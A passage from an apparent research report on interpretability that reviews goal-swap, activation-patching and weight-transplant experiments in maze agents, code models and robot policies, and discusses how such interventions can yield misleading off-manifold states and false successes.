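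### Was it vision, the world model or the planner?

LeWorldModel fell from 85% to 27% and DINO-WM from 74% to 11% on Avoid-T, even though it looks like the easiest variant because the agent only has to move across an open floor. The true-state models succeeded almost every time, so the recordings contained enough information to learn how the agent moves. The drops came from learning through images, perhaps because these models, like the encoders Wiedemer and colleagues studied, can misrepresent new arrangements of familiar objects.

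The Sensorimotor World Model stayed at 85% on Avoid-T. It uses the same kind of network as LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to infer which action led from one state to the next, which forces it to represent what the agent controls. That may well have helped on Avoid-T, although it did worse than LeWorldModel on Stack-T.

Vision can't fully explain the failures on the object-handling variants. Even with exact states and the correct target, success on the peg task fell from over 70% to between 17% and 25% when the peg had to be removed instead of inserted. The planner received the goal directly, which leaves the world model and the planner as possible causes. The true-state models' prediction errors suggest a problem in the world model, since they were 70 to 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, though these ratios exaggerate the problem because the Push-T errors were tiny.

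However, a model's prediction error does not reliably indicate how well it plans. On Avoid-T, DINO-WM's error over five steps rose by only 14%, but its planning collapsed. The Sensorimotor World Model's error was 84 times higher on Cube-Hop than on Cube, yet it planned slightly better on Cube-Hop. Two of the true-state models predicted the ordinary Cube task almost perfectly but solved at most 30% of it, possibly because of how the planner measured distance to the target.

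Running the same planner in the real simulator would show how many failures come from the planner. Training some models on the variants would also help, since part of each drop may occur because the task is harder, not because the combination is unfamiliar.

These systems have a separate goal by design and still fail on many unseen combinations, so a failed natural run doesn't show that an agent's goal is entangled with its world model.

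### Covering the mechanisms instead of the combinations

Nam and colleagues argue that training data need not cover every combination of state and action, which would be unrealistic. It matters more that the data cover the local mechanisms, meaning the few things that determine each part of the next state. For example, where a pushed block ends up depends on where the agent touches it and in which direction it pushes, but not on the target's position.

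This can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Five factors with ten values each have 100,000 combinations. If the block's movement depends on only two of the factors, there are 100 local cases to learn, and a new combination of all five may contain no new local case.

Nam and colleagues state this as a conditional result. Suppose that training has covered the relevant local inputs, and that the model's error on the k-th part of the state is never more than εₖ on those inputs. Then its error on any new combination that uses only such inputs is at most

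√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + εₖ²)

where the sum runs over all the parts. The model must also have learned the right mechanisms and be able to tell which kind of situation it is in, such as free movement, contact or grasping. Expert recordings don't guarantee either, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that ignores the action has learned the wrong mechanism however good its training error is.

The argument fits the results. Free movement has few interacting factors, whereas pulling out a peg probably involves forces and positions that rarely occurred together while the expert was pushing it in. The argument also implies that an empty cell in the table of goals and mazes isn't always new to the world model, since the agent may already have explored every corridor of that maze.

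### Simulating before acting

*Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Obelisk Team, 2025) describes an agent built to solve a withheld combination. The agent acts in a small grid world with zombies that harm it, "angels" that kill zombies, and a single-use block that can either kill a zombie or break down a door. In the test, the angels are behind one door and a distracting cow is behind another. The best plan is to use the block to break down the angels' door so that they can kill the zombies.

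The agent's training tasks could include any two of zombies, angels and such blocks, but never all three. The team trained the world model separately and withheld the combination from it as well. The agent first makes three simulated attempts and remembers what happened, then makes one real attempt of 30 steps.

In its first simulated attempt, the agent rarely opened the angels' door, which gives a baseline for what it does by habit. By the real attempt, it opened the door much more often, and about 85% of the time when the simulated attempts took place in the real game instead of its own world model. Its total reward remained well below the maximum.

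The substitution worked about as well when the team passed the real game's next states through the world model's compression step. So the world model's main weakness was predicting what happens next, and the agent could use good predictions when it had them. Few of the other experiments separate the quality of a world model from the agent's use of it so clearly.

The team then changed the reward that the agent experienced in the simulated attempts when an angel killed a zombie, leaving everything else alone:

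| Simulated reward | Opened the angels' door in the real attempt |
|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 86% |
| 0 | 61% |
| −4 | 25% |

The agent evidently used what it had simulated. It still opened the door in 61% of attempts when the reward was zero. This may be partly habit and partly sensible, since dead zombies can't hurt it.

All 5,000 test runs used one task, with the doors sometimes swapped, so the evidence is narrower than the number of runs suggests. The withheld combination consisted of things in the environment, and the real reward never changed. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can plan in an unfamiliar mixture of familiar elements, but it doesn't test whether the agent could pursue a different familiar goal there.

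## What happens when a goal representation is changed inside a trained agent?

Changing an internal state that seems to hold a goal redirects some trained agents. But many of these experiments edit or add activations instead of copying them from another run, and none shows that a copied goal redirects the agent in a familiar environment that was never paired with that goal during training.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze-solving network

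*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the upper-right five-by-five region of a randomly generated maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the upper-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The maze therefore partly determines which goal the network pursues, which already contradicts the high-level model, because that model has no arrow from the environment to G.

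About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values laid over the maze. Eleven of them track the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these eleven with those from a run in another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This is an interchange intervention with a sensible control, but the 40% is not an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because it counts any change of move, whether or not the new move leads towards the copied position. For some copied positions the right move at the fork stays the same, so an unchanged move can be correct.

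A second control used eleven other channels chosen at random. Copying the cheese channels from an arbitrary maze changed the network's move probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.54% for the random channels. But copying the cheese channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place still changed the probabilities by 0.88%, so these channels probably carry information besides the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts.

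They also edited the channels by hand, without using a source run. Setting a single value in one channel to 5.5 often drew the network towards the matching part of the maze. They scored these edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path to each target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all eleven. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.695 means that the network follows the whole path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, although it may still reach the target by a detour.

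Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also store the cheese's position somewhere outside the eleven channels. The edits raised the chance of reaching a target at every distance, but they worked less well in larger mazes and for targets farther from the route between the start and the top-right corner. Copying activations also worked less well for such targets. When the cheese in the source maze was in the bottom right, the network still mostly went to the top right.

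If we treat the target square as the goal and the walls as the environment, most of these targets are new goals, because the cheese was never there in training. Mini and colleagues don't report separate scores for seen and unseen combinations. The pattern suggests that the edits work best near places the network already tended to visit.

It is also unclear whether these channels hold a goal at all. A record of where the cheese is fits in W, the world model, at least as well as in G. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, so the network may have kept its goal and acted on a changed view of the maze. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original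 maze. A similar vector for the upper-right corner is a better candidate for a goal. Adding it made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make that less likely.

### Making a Sokoban agent take the longer route

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without a built-in world model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the agent's activations, to predict for every square from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction, if any, it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than the same kind of probe applied to the raw board. When the researchers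 made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan the probes read from its activations became more accurate.

They then built levels that each had a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, they added vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

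| Layer edited | Longer walk | Random vectors | Longer push | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one random probe to the next. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the longer push in the third layer, where the trained probes succeeded about twenty times as often as the random ones.

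These results support the *plan* part of the high-level model. The edits specified only part of the route, and the agent worked out the rest and still solved the puzzle. A lookup table of moves would have no plan to edit. One could also interpret the "never" vectors as imaginary walls, in which case the edits changed the agent's world model and the agent planned around the walls.

Under either interpretation, the agent was trying to get the boxes onto the targets both before and after the intervention. Every level has this goal, so no run with a different goal exists to copy from. The handmade levels were new to the agent, but Bush and colleagues added vectors to its activations rather than copying activations from another run. The experiment is good evidence that editing an agent's activations can change its plan, but it leaves open whether the agent stores its goal separately.

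### Transplanting weights instead of activations

*Searching for Goals* describes more fully the Craftax agent from the first section, whose goal, if it has one, is in its weights. The raw observation usually makes the best next step obvious, and probes could read the agent's likely goals from it as well as from the agent's activations. Adding the probes' vectors to those activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

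Weights worked better. The method had three steps:

1. Retrain a copy of the agent for 50 million steps with a different reward, for example only for killing cows, while heavily penalising changes to its weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed, and transplant the most changed ones into the original agent.
3. Measure the original agent's average reward on the new objective over 1,000 episodes.

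Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the retrained copy's 5,000,000 weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well as the copy. The number is small partly because the penalty in the first step discourages large changes to many weights. A useful control would be to transplant the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same copy.

In a weight transplant, as in a goal swap, the source supplies a goal, the base supplies everything else, and behaviour changes in the predicted direction. But retrained weights can contain new skills, whereas an activation copied from another run can contain only what the unchanged network computed on that run. Fifty thousand retrained weights could easily encode rules such as "if a cow is nearby, attack it". *Searching for Goals* leans towards this explanation and describes the result as partly retargetable reflexes, without long-term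 planning. The transplanted weights also seemed specific to particular goals, and there was no common set of goal weights that could be redirected to any target.

The resulting combination of goal and environment was also not new, because the copy had learned to kill cows in Craftax, the same environment in which the original agent then killed them. For most of the new objectives, the original agent had already received a reward the first time it completed the task in each episode, so it had some of the skill.

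A small change could make a transplant a fair test of unseen combinations. For example, the researcher could retrain the copy to hunt cows only in open grassland, transplant the weights, and test the agent in caves it already knows how to navigate. The agent should combine the goal with what it knows about caves if the weights contain a goal, but do worse there if they contain grassland reflexes. The researcher would also need to test the retrained copy in the caves, because it is the closest thing to a natural run on that combination.

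### Decoding a language model's map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B as an agent that reads a grid as text, reasons about it and chooses a move. A non-linear probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares from the model's activations just before it began to reason, while a linear probe identified only 39.1% on 11-by-11 grids. The decoded maps were coarse and often marked several squares around the true goal as the goal, but the best guess of the goal's location was on average less than two squares away, even in 15-by-15 grids.

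On average across conditions, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. This is consistent with an agent that pursues its goal with a poor world model, but an imperfect probe could also happen to agree with the agent's errors.

The probes could also recover part of a plan. After the model had reasoned, a decoder predicted its next move with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Longer plans were harder to recover. All of the first five moves were predicted correctly at most 7.3% of the time, which is still above the 0.1% or so expected from guessing.

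Arghal and colleagues also intervened, in a preliminary experiment on seven-by-seven grids. They made pairs of grids that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent, and kept pairs in which the model moved correctly in both grids but no single move was correct in both. They then copied activations from one run into the other, trying the text of the whole grid, only the squares that differed, and the points just before and just after the model's reasoning. Copying at any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying at every layer at once did change it when they copied either the grid text or the last position before the answer. In a control where the same move was correct in both grids, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

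The success of copying every layer is weaker evidence than it looks. Copying the grid text's activations at every layer is much like showing the model the other grid, and copying those at the last position may only transfer a finished decision. When only the goal has moved, the base and source also share the same walls and starting square, so the swap recreates the source's own combination of goal and environment. As in the first section, a swap that copies everything passes such a test. The study does not report which grids the model was trained on, but these swaps could not have produced a new combination anyway.

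*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar contrast between reading a state and controlling it. A probe could read how decisive an agent was about its next action from the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. But copying a small part of that state from another run never produced the intended action, and copying the whole state produced it in only 20.8% of pairs at the best layer. Adding a direction associated with the intended action produced it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction.

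### Carrying a sub-goal into another programming language

The most successful goal swaps so far come from a model that writes code. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct short sequences of tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something in it. The goal is the next task in the sequence, and the environment is the program so far, including its programming language.

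The researchers first looked for attention heads that carry the next task. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. The researchers trained a mask that selected 122 heads whose outputs, when copied from a run in one language, would make the model start the same task in another language. They selected the heads on prompts with a single check and then used them on 253 longer lists, so the selection was not tailored to those lists.

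These heads' output was taken from a Python run, a few tokens before the code for the task began, and injected into an unfinished C++ program. The model then carried out the Python run's task 96% of the time. The C++ code had to differ from the Python code, so the heads can't have carried only a finished string of code. Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial implementations.

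A second experiment comes closer to the goal swap in this report. The base and source programs had completed the same first tasks but had different tasks next. From that point on, a broader set of 250 heads read the task list from the source run, while the rest of the model kept reading the base's list. The model wrote the source's next task in the base's language about 94% of the time.

The researchers also swapped what the heads were searching for in the list. This seems to depend on which tasks the model has already finished. Suppose the base has finished task a and has b and d left, while the source has finished both a and b. After the swap, the model should skip b and write d. It did so about 57% of the time, compared with about 3% when the researchers swapped the same number of random heads. This swap is closer to changing W than G, because it changes the model's record of its progress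 and leaves the list alone.

Sen Sharma and colleagues do not report which pairings of task and language occurred in Qwen's training, but common ones, such as a palindrome check in C++, almost certainly did. A model with a separate stored routine for every task in every language could therefore pass these swaps, just as the table agent passes on seen combinations. That seems an unlikely way to write varied code, but the swaps don't rule it out.

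### Robots that repeat the old movement

In robots, the effect of changing a goal representation depends heavily on where and when the researcher intervenes. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) uses OpenVLA, a policy that turns a camera image and an instruction into movements. The paper's ten tasks share one simulated scene, so only the instruction determines the goal.

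| Intervention | Layer | Robot did the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector at the words of the instruction | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Add fixed vectors later, or copy activations once before the movement | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Copy activations at every step of producing the movement | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Copy activations at every step of producing the movement | 24 | 15 of 18 |

A fairly clear explanation for the failures is that OpenVLA returns to the original instruction. It produces each movement one number at a time and can attend to the instruction before every number. Copying the state at the end of the prompt once, at layer 16, shifted the first number 95% of the way to its value for the other task, but shifted the next five at most 4% of the way. *STAGE* (2026) also copied OpenVLA's activations at layer 16, in 100 examples with a changed target, and moved the action closer to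 the intended one in only 37% of them.

OpenVLA was fine-tuned on all ten tasks in this scene, so every redirected run ended in a combination of goal and environment it had seen in training. The environment also never changed, because the copied activations came from the same camera image with a different instruction. Srivastava and Aqlan also ran the robot 24 times with instructions that recombined familiar parts. In five of those runs, it instead did a similar task from its training, such as putting the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese. Swapping the internal goal to one of these new combinations would have been more informative than another swap between trained tasks.

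In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a robot policy's activations during one task and copied them into a run with a different task and scene, overwriting two late layers of the part that produces movements. With the policy π0.5, the robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 runs and completed the current run's task in only 2.6%. A random change of the same size had no such effect. The override was much weaker in two of the other policies, at 52.1% and 57.0%.

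This looks like an almost perfect goal swap only when the object stays where it was in the recording. On a real robot arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the new position without the copied activations, but with them it went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper even if nothing was there. The copied activations contained a movement to a fixed place, like the one that sends the agent straight ahead in the first section's maze.

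Grant and colleagues copied layers close to the final movement, so we can't conclude from this result that π0.5 has no separate goal. In another experiment, they removed the instruction from five policies and edited the language part of each at the position where the instruction had been. This restored the right choice of task in four policies, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The goal may well be in the language part, but restoring a task in its usual scene tests a combination seen in training. They do not separate their results by whether fine-tuning had paired the task with the scene.

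*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) tested a robot policy, π0, on tasks left out of its training. For each familiar task, the study averaged π0's internal states at the words of the instruction over 20 demonstrations. Blending the averages for two familiar tasks let the robot complete some new tasks that combined parts of both. Six of the new tasks took place in the same scene as the originals, so only the goal was new. Six others required the robot to put an object from one set of tasks onto a cabinet or stove that it had learned to use in another, which is closer to an unseen combination of goal and environment. But blending gives the policy a mixture of two instructions rather than swapping one goal for another, so it doesn't show that either goal works by itself in a scene where the robot has never pursued it.

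### The missing experiment

None of these results is a clear pass on unseen combinations. Sen Sharma and colleagues come closest, because the goal and the environment both differ between the two runs and the model adapts the copied task to its new surroundings. To pass, they would need the same result for a task and a language that were never paired in training. Grant and colleagues' results for π0.5 would count as a failure of that particular split between goal and environment, whether or not the combinations were seen, because the robot ignored where the object was.

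The missing experiment needs an agent with a complete training record. Suppose a robot learns nine tasks in three scenes that contain the same objects in different places, and each task is absent from one scene. That gives 27 combinations of task and scene, 18 seen and nine unseen, with six tasks practised in each scene. The researcher chooses the layer and fits the alignment map using only swaps that should produce seen combinations. The robot then attempts the nine unseen combinations without any swaps. Next, the researcher copies the representation of each task from each of the two scenes where the robot practised it into the scene where it didn't, using each of that scene's six practised tasks as the base. This makes 12 swaps for each unseen combination and 108 in all. Because each task is copied from two scenes with different layouts, it would be easy to spot a swap that copied a movement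 to a fixed place.

Current robot policies may be a poor choice for this test, because the results of Fang and colleagues suggest that these policies would fail most of the natural runs, leaving few swaps to score. A small code-writing model trained from scratch might be easier. A researcher could remove every C++ palindrome check from its training data, keep the Python palindrome checks and the other C++ checks, and test whether the palindrome goal still carries over to C++.

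## Could the intervention itself produce the pass or the failure?

The intervention can produce either. A goal swap joins parts of two runs, which may create an off-manifold state, one unlike any in the network's natural runs. The network's behavior in such a state may reveal little about how it normally works. This is the main objection to testing unseen combinations, because swaps that produce them seem the most likely to create off-manifold states. But these states can make a bad split pass as well as make a good one fail, and swaps that produce seen combinations can create them too.

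### An unusual input and an off-manifold state

If a researcher gives the agent the ball as its goal in maze 1, the input is unusual, but the internal state isn't off-manifold because the network computed it from a real input and nobody edited it. The agent may still handle the situation badly, but an intervention wouldn't be the cause.

Swapping the ball into a run where the goal is the key in maze 1 assembles the network's state from parts. If the network stores goal and maze in separate places, and stores each the same way every time, the assembled state is exactly the one it produces when its goal in maze 1 is the ball. But if the network stores the ball a little differently in each maze, or keeps some information about the key somewhere the swap doesn't change, the assembled state may not match the state from any natural run.

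A researcher who compares the swapped state only with states from training will find it unusual in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the researcher needs natural runs on the unseen combination.

### Why swaps leave the set of natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, proved that copying coordinates between states eventually leads outside the set of natural states, unless that set has a very particular shape. In their simplest case, the natural states form a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Two of these states are (r, 0) and (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge.

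In general, if a researcher tries every pair of natural states and every choice of coordinates to copy, the swaps all stay inside the set of natural states only if that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. This is because a researcher can build any such combination by starting from a natural state with one of the desired values and copying in the others, one at a time, from natural states that have them. If no swap leaves the set, the finished combination must be in it. If the set is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, it must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Without convexity, separate points can also qualify, such as the four corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the axes.

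The same reasoning applies to a goal swap if we treat the goal part as one coordinate and everything else as the other. The natural states then have to pair every goal part with every version of the rest, but an incomplete training grid leaves some of those pairs out. In the four-by-four example, every swap with an unseen result produces one of the missing pairs, even if the network's parts are perfectly separate.

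Training never included the pairs in those gaps, so it never corrected what the later layers do with them. But this is equally true when the agent meets the ball in maze 1 as a real input. If that natural run would produce the same state as the swap, a failure after the swap comes from the agent, not the intervention.

Filling the grid doesn't remove the problem either. If the code for each goal varies a little with the maze, the natural states are more like the disc than the four corners, and a swap between two seen combinations can also land outside them. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, produced states that diverged from natural ones. They measured the total distance the altered states would have to move to become a matching set of natural states, and for each method it was greater than the distance between two sets of natural states. They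 stress that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods.

### When leaving the natural states does no harm

Some differences disappear in the next step of the computation. If the swap adds an unnatural component v to the state, and the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W with Wv = 0, the layer computes the same result with or without v.

Other differences remain but have no effect on behaviour. Suppose one number stores the goal, positive for the key and negative for the ball. Its size is about 3 in maze 1 and about 1 in maze 2. Copying the value for the ball from maze 2 into maze 1 gives about −1, which never occurs naturally in maze 1. If the later layers respond only to the sign, the agent still goes for the ball. Grant and colleagues count such a case as harmless, because the swap has correctly identified where the network stores the variable.

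They add that whether a swap is harmful depends on the claim it is meant to support. The same swap would mislead a researcher who wanted to know the exact values the network uses in maze 1. The claim behind a goal swap is usually that the network's own planner reads the copied part and acts on it, so the swap is harmful when something else produces the action.

### Right and wrong answers from hidden pathways

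Grant and colleagues use "hidden pathway" for any part of a network that is inactive in natural runs but affects the output after an intervention. One of their small networks adds three units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is inactive in every natural state. Adding the average difference between the classes to two class-B states makes the network classify both as class A, with scores of 0.5 and 0.25. The 0.5 comes entirely from the inactive unit, and the 0.25 comes from a unit that class A normally uses. The output alone doesn't show which change used the network's normal mechanism.

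A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. When the researchers added a second input to the network, the state that had activated the silent unit still led to class A when that input was low. At 0.9, it led to an unrelated class C, which no natural state in the example does at that value. A goal swap could similarly work in one maze and fail in another for reasons unrelated to the goal. The researchers therefore recommend testing each intervention in a range of contexts.

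False failures can arise in much the same way. Suppose an agent stores two copies of its goal, and its planner uses only the first. The copies always agree in natural runs. A later unit activates only when they disagree, so it has never been active, and training did not determine its effect. A researcher who swaps the first copy gives the planner the right goal but also activates this unit, which may make the agent move backwards. The agent would then fail the test even though the researcher had found the copy its planner uses.

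Someone who dismisses failed swaps because the states might be unnatural therefore has to treat successful ones with the same suspicion.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers have argued about false successes since Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their example is a network that returns its input x unchanged. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

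Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying the third unit from the source changes the output to 5, as it should. Copying along a direction halfway between the first two units also changes the output to 5. The base and source differ along this direction because their first units differ, and writing the difference back also changes the second unit, which has a weight of 2.

| Run | Hidden units | Contributions to the output | Output | Distance from the nearest natural state |
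|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Source | 5, 0, 5 | 0 + 0 + 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Third unit copied | 1, 0, 5 | 0 + 0 + 5 | 5 | 2.83 |
| Mixed direction copied | 3, 2, 1 | 0 + 4 + 1 | 5 | 2.45 |

Both swaps produce states outside the natural ones, which all have the form (x, 0, x). The misleading swap ends up closer to the natural states than the faithful one does, so distance would be a poor guide here to which swap is faithful.

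Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must work out who receives something. They used DAS to find a single direction in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task. Copying the layer's entire activity strengthened the model's preference for the correct name by 8%, the opposite of what the swap should do. Copying only the learned direction weakened it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. The effect of a direction in the residual stream, the main channel between layers, fell much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

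Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test also rejects good explanations. In the small network, the third unit is the right one to copy, but removing the part of its direction that the output weights ignore leaves only 20% of the effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. A large drop therefore doesn't prove that a direction is misleading.

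They also pointed out that the learned direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. They regard that as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had preferred to measure the shift in preference because several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part can matter without changing the answer on its own. That is a fair reason to look at preferences, but an IIA of 4.2% would clearly not count as a pass.

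Wu and colleagues make a weaker argument in the reply when they write that interchange interventions, by construction, produce only states that real inputs can produce. This holds when a researcher copies a whole state but not just part of one, as both swaps in the table show.

The dispute does not rule out false successes, but it provides little evidence about how often they occur. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are somewhat arbitrary in such a small network, since rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions.

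### Reading one thing and writing another

The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe don't need a dormant pathway. They need one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output, both of which may be active in normal use. For a linear map with a single copied coordinate, the swapped state is

h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

where the map reads the difference between the two runs along r and writes it back along w. A rotation forces r and w to be the same direction, but a more general linear map lets them differ. It can then read one feature and use it to control something unrelated.

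Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists whenever the two groups are well separated and tightly clustered compared with the distances along the steering direction. Under stricter conditions a rotation is enough, because it can use a direction that lies partly along both.

Their first experiment tested a made-up grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so that "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". The language model Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule. Even so, a rotation combined with a small linear map made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences. When the researchers moved the model's state within the two dimensions the map had found, gender varied along one diagonal and the choice of verb along the other. For the real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the two directions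 were not at right angles, and the natural states already lay in the regions that produce the right verbs.

The second experiment is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might store whether the last digits produce a carry. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a map that did this well in Llama-3.1-8B, but two checks cast doubt on it:

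- Deleting the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- The same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6% each time.

The second check is more convincing. We would not expect a real carry to add 7, so the fact that the map easily produced that result suggests it was also creating the 10. The first check is less decisive because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The model may still store the carry in some non-linear form.

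Testing on new vocabulary doesn't necessarily reveal a parasite feature. In a further test, a map used the topic of a review, food or entertainment, to control whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, making the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The steering direction may also be active for other inputs, so the swapped state can resemble one that the model produces naturally, and a check for off-manifold states might not detect the problem.

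In a maze agent, a parasite could read a goal label that the planner never uses and write it along a direction that makes the agent turn right. The swap would pass in mazes where the ball is on the right but fail where the ball is straight ahead, unless the later layers happened to convert the same change into a different move. Varying the layout therefore makes a simple parasite much less likely to pass. Unseen combinations help for the same reason, as long as the researcher didn't use them to fit the map.

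### Planting pathways on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful swaps used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit stays inactive until the state at a later layer goes further in some direction than it does on any of the benchmark's prompts, so the models' answers on those prompts don't change. When an intervention succeeds, the researchers can switch the pathways off and check whether it still succeeds.

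The study covered 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. In one task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the other, it chooses between a singular and a plural verb. Three kinds of pathway push individual neurons outside their natural range. A fourth spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

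On the gender task, DAS relied heavily on the first three kinds of pathway. When the researchers trained it with these pathways in place, 81% to 100% of its successes got more than half of their decision margin from them. For the fourth kind, the share was 6% to 25%. On the verb task, the share for the first three kinds was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

These percentages show that gradient descent will use a shortcut when one is available, because DAS rewards the right output regardless of how the network produces it. They don't measure how often real networks have such pathways, because the researchers designed the planted units to have a strong effect as soon as a state went slightly too far, and half of the units pushed towards an answer that an intervention might be meant to produce.

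The researchers then measured how well each check identified the wrong-mechanism successes, using the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. The ranges below cover all four models and both tasks.

| Check | Pathways outside neurons' natural ranges | Pathways within them |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
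| Test proposed by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity towards nearby natural states, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Mahalanobis distance accounts for natural states varying more in some directions than in others. Grant and colleagues propose a test that isolates the unnatural part of a swapped state, adds it to ordinary runs and checks whether their output changes.

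Distance to the nearest natural state was often worse than guessing at telling real successes from false ones, because the false successes tended to lie closer to the natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change.

Clamping works better because it checks what happens after the swap. The researchers record the range of each later neuron in natural runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the swapped run while holding every neuron within its range, and measure how much of the preference for the new answer disappears. In Makelov's small network, the second unit is always 0 in natural runs. Holding it there changes the misleading swap's output from 5 back to 1 but leaves the faithful swap's output at 5. The method is much less reliable when every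 neuron stays within its range and only their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen also applied clamping to the four models without planted pathways. Among successful interventions of the standard kinds, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% depended strongly on neurons outside their natural ranges, and none did in Qwen. This is reassuring about the methods researchers use most. But in the models with planted pathways, the same measurement caught 80% to 94% of false successes of the first three kinds and at most 2.6% of the fourth, so a low rate in an unmodified model is almost no evidence against unnatural combinations of individually normal neurons.

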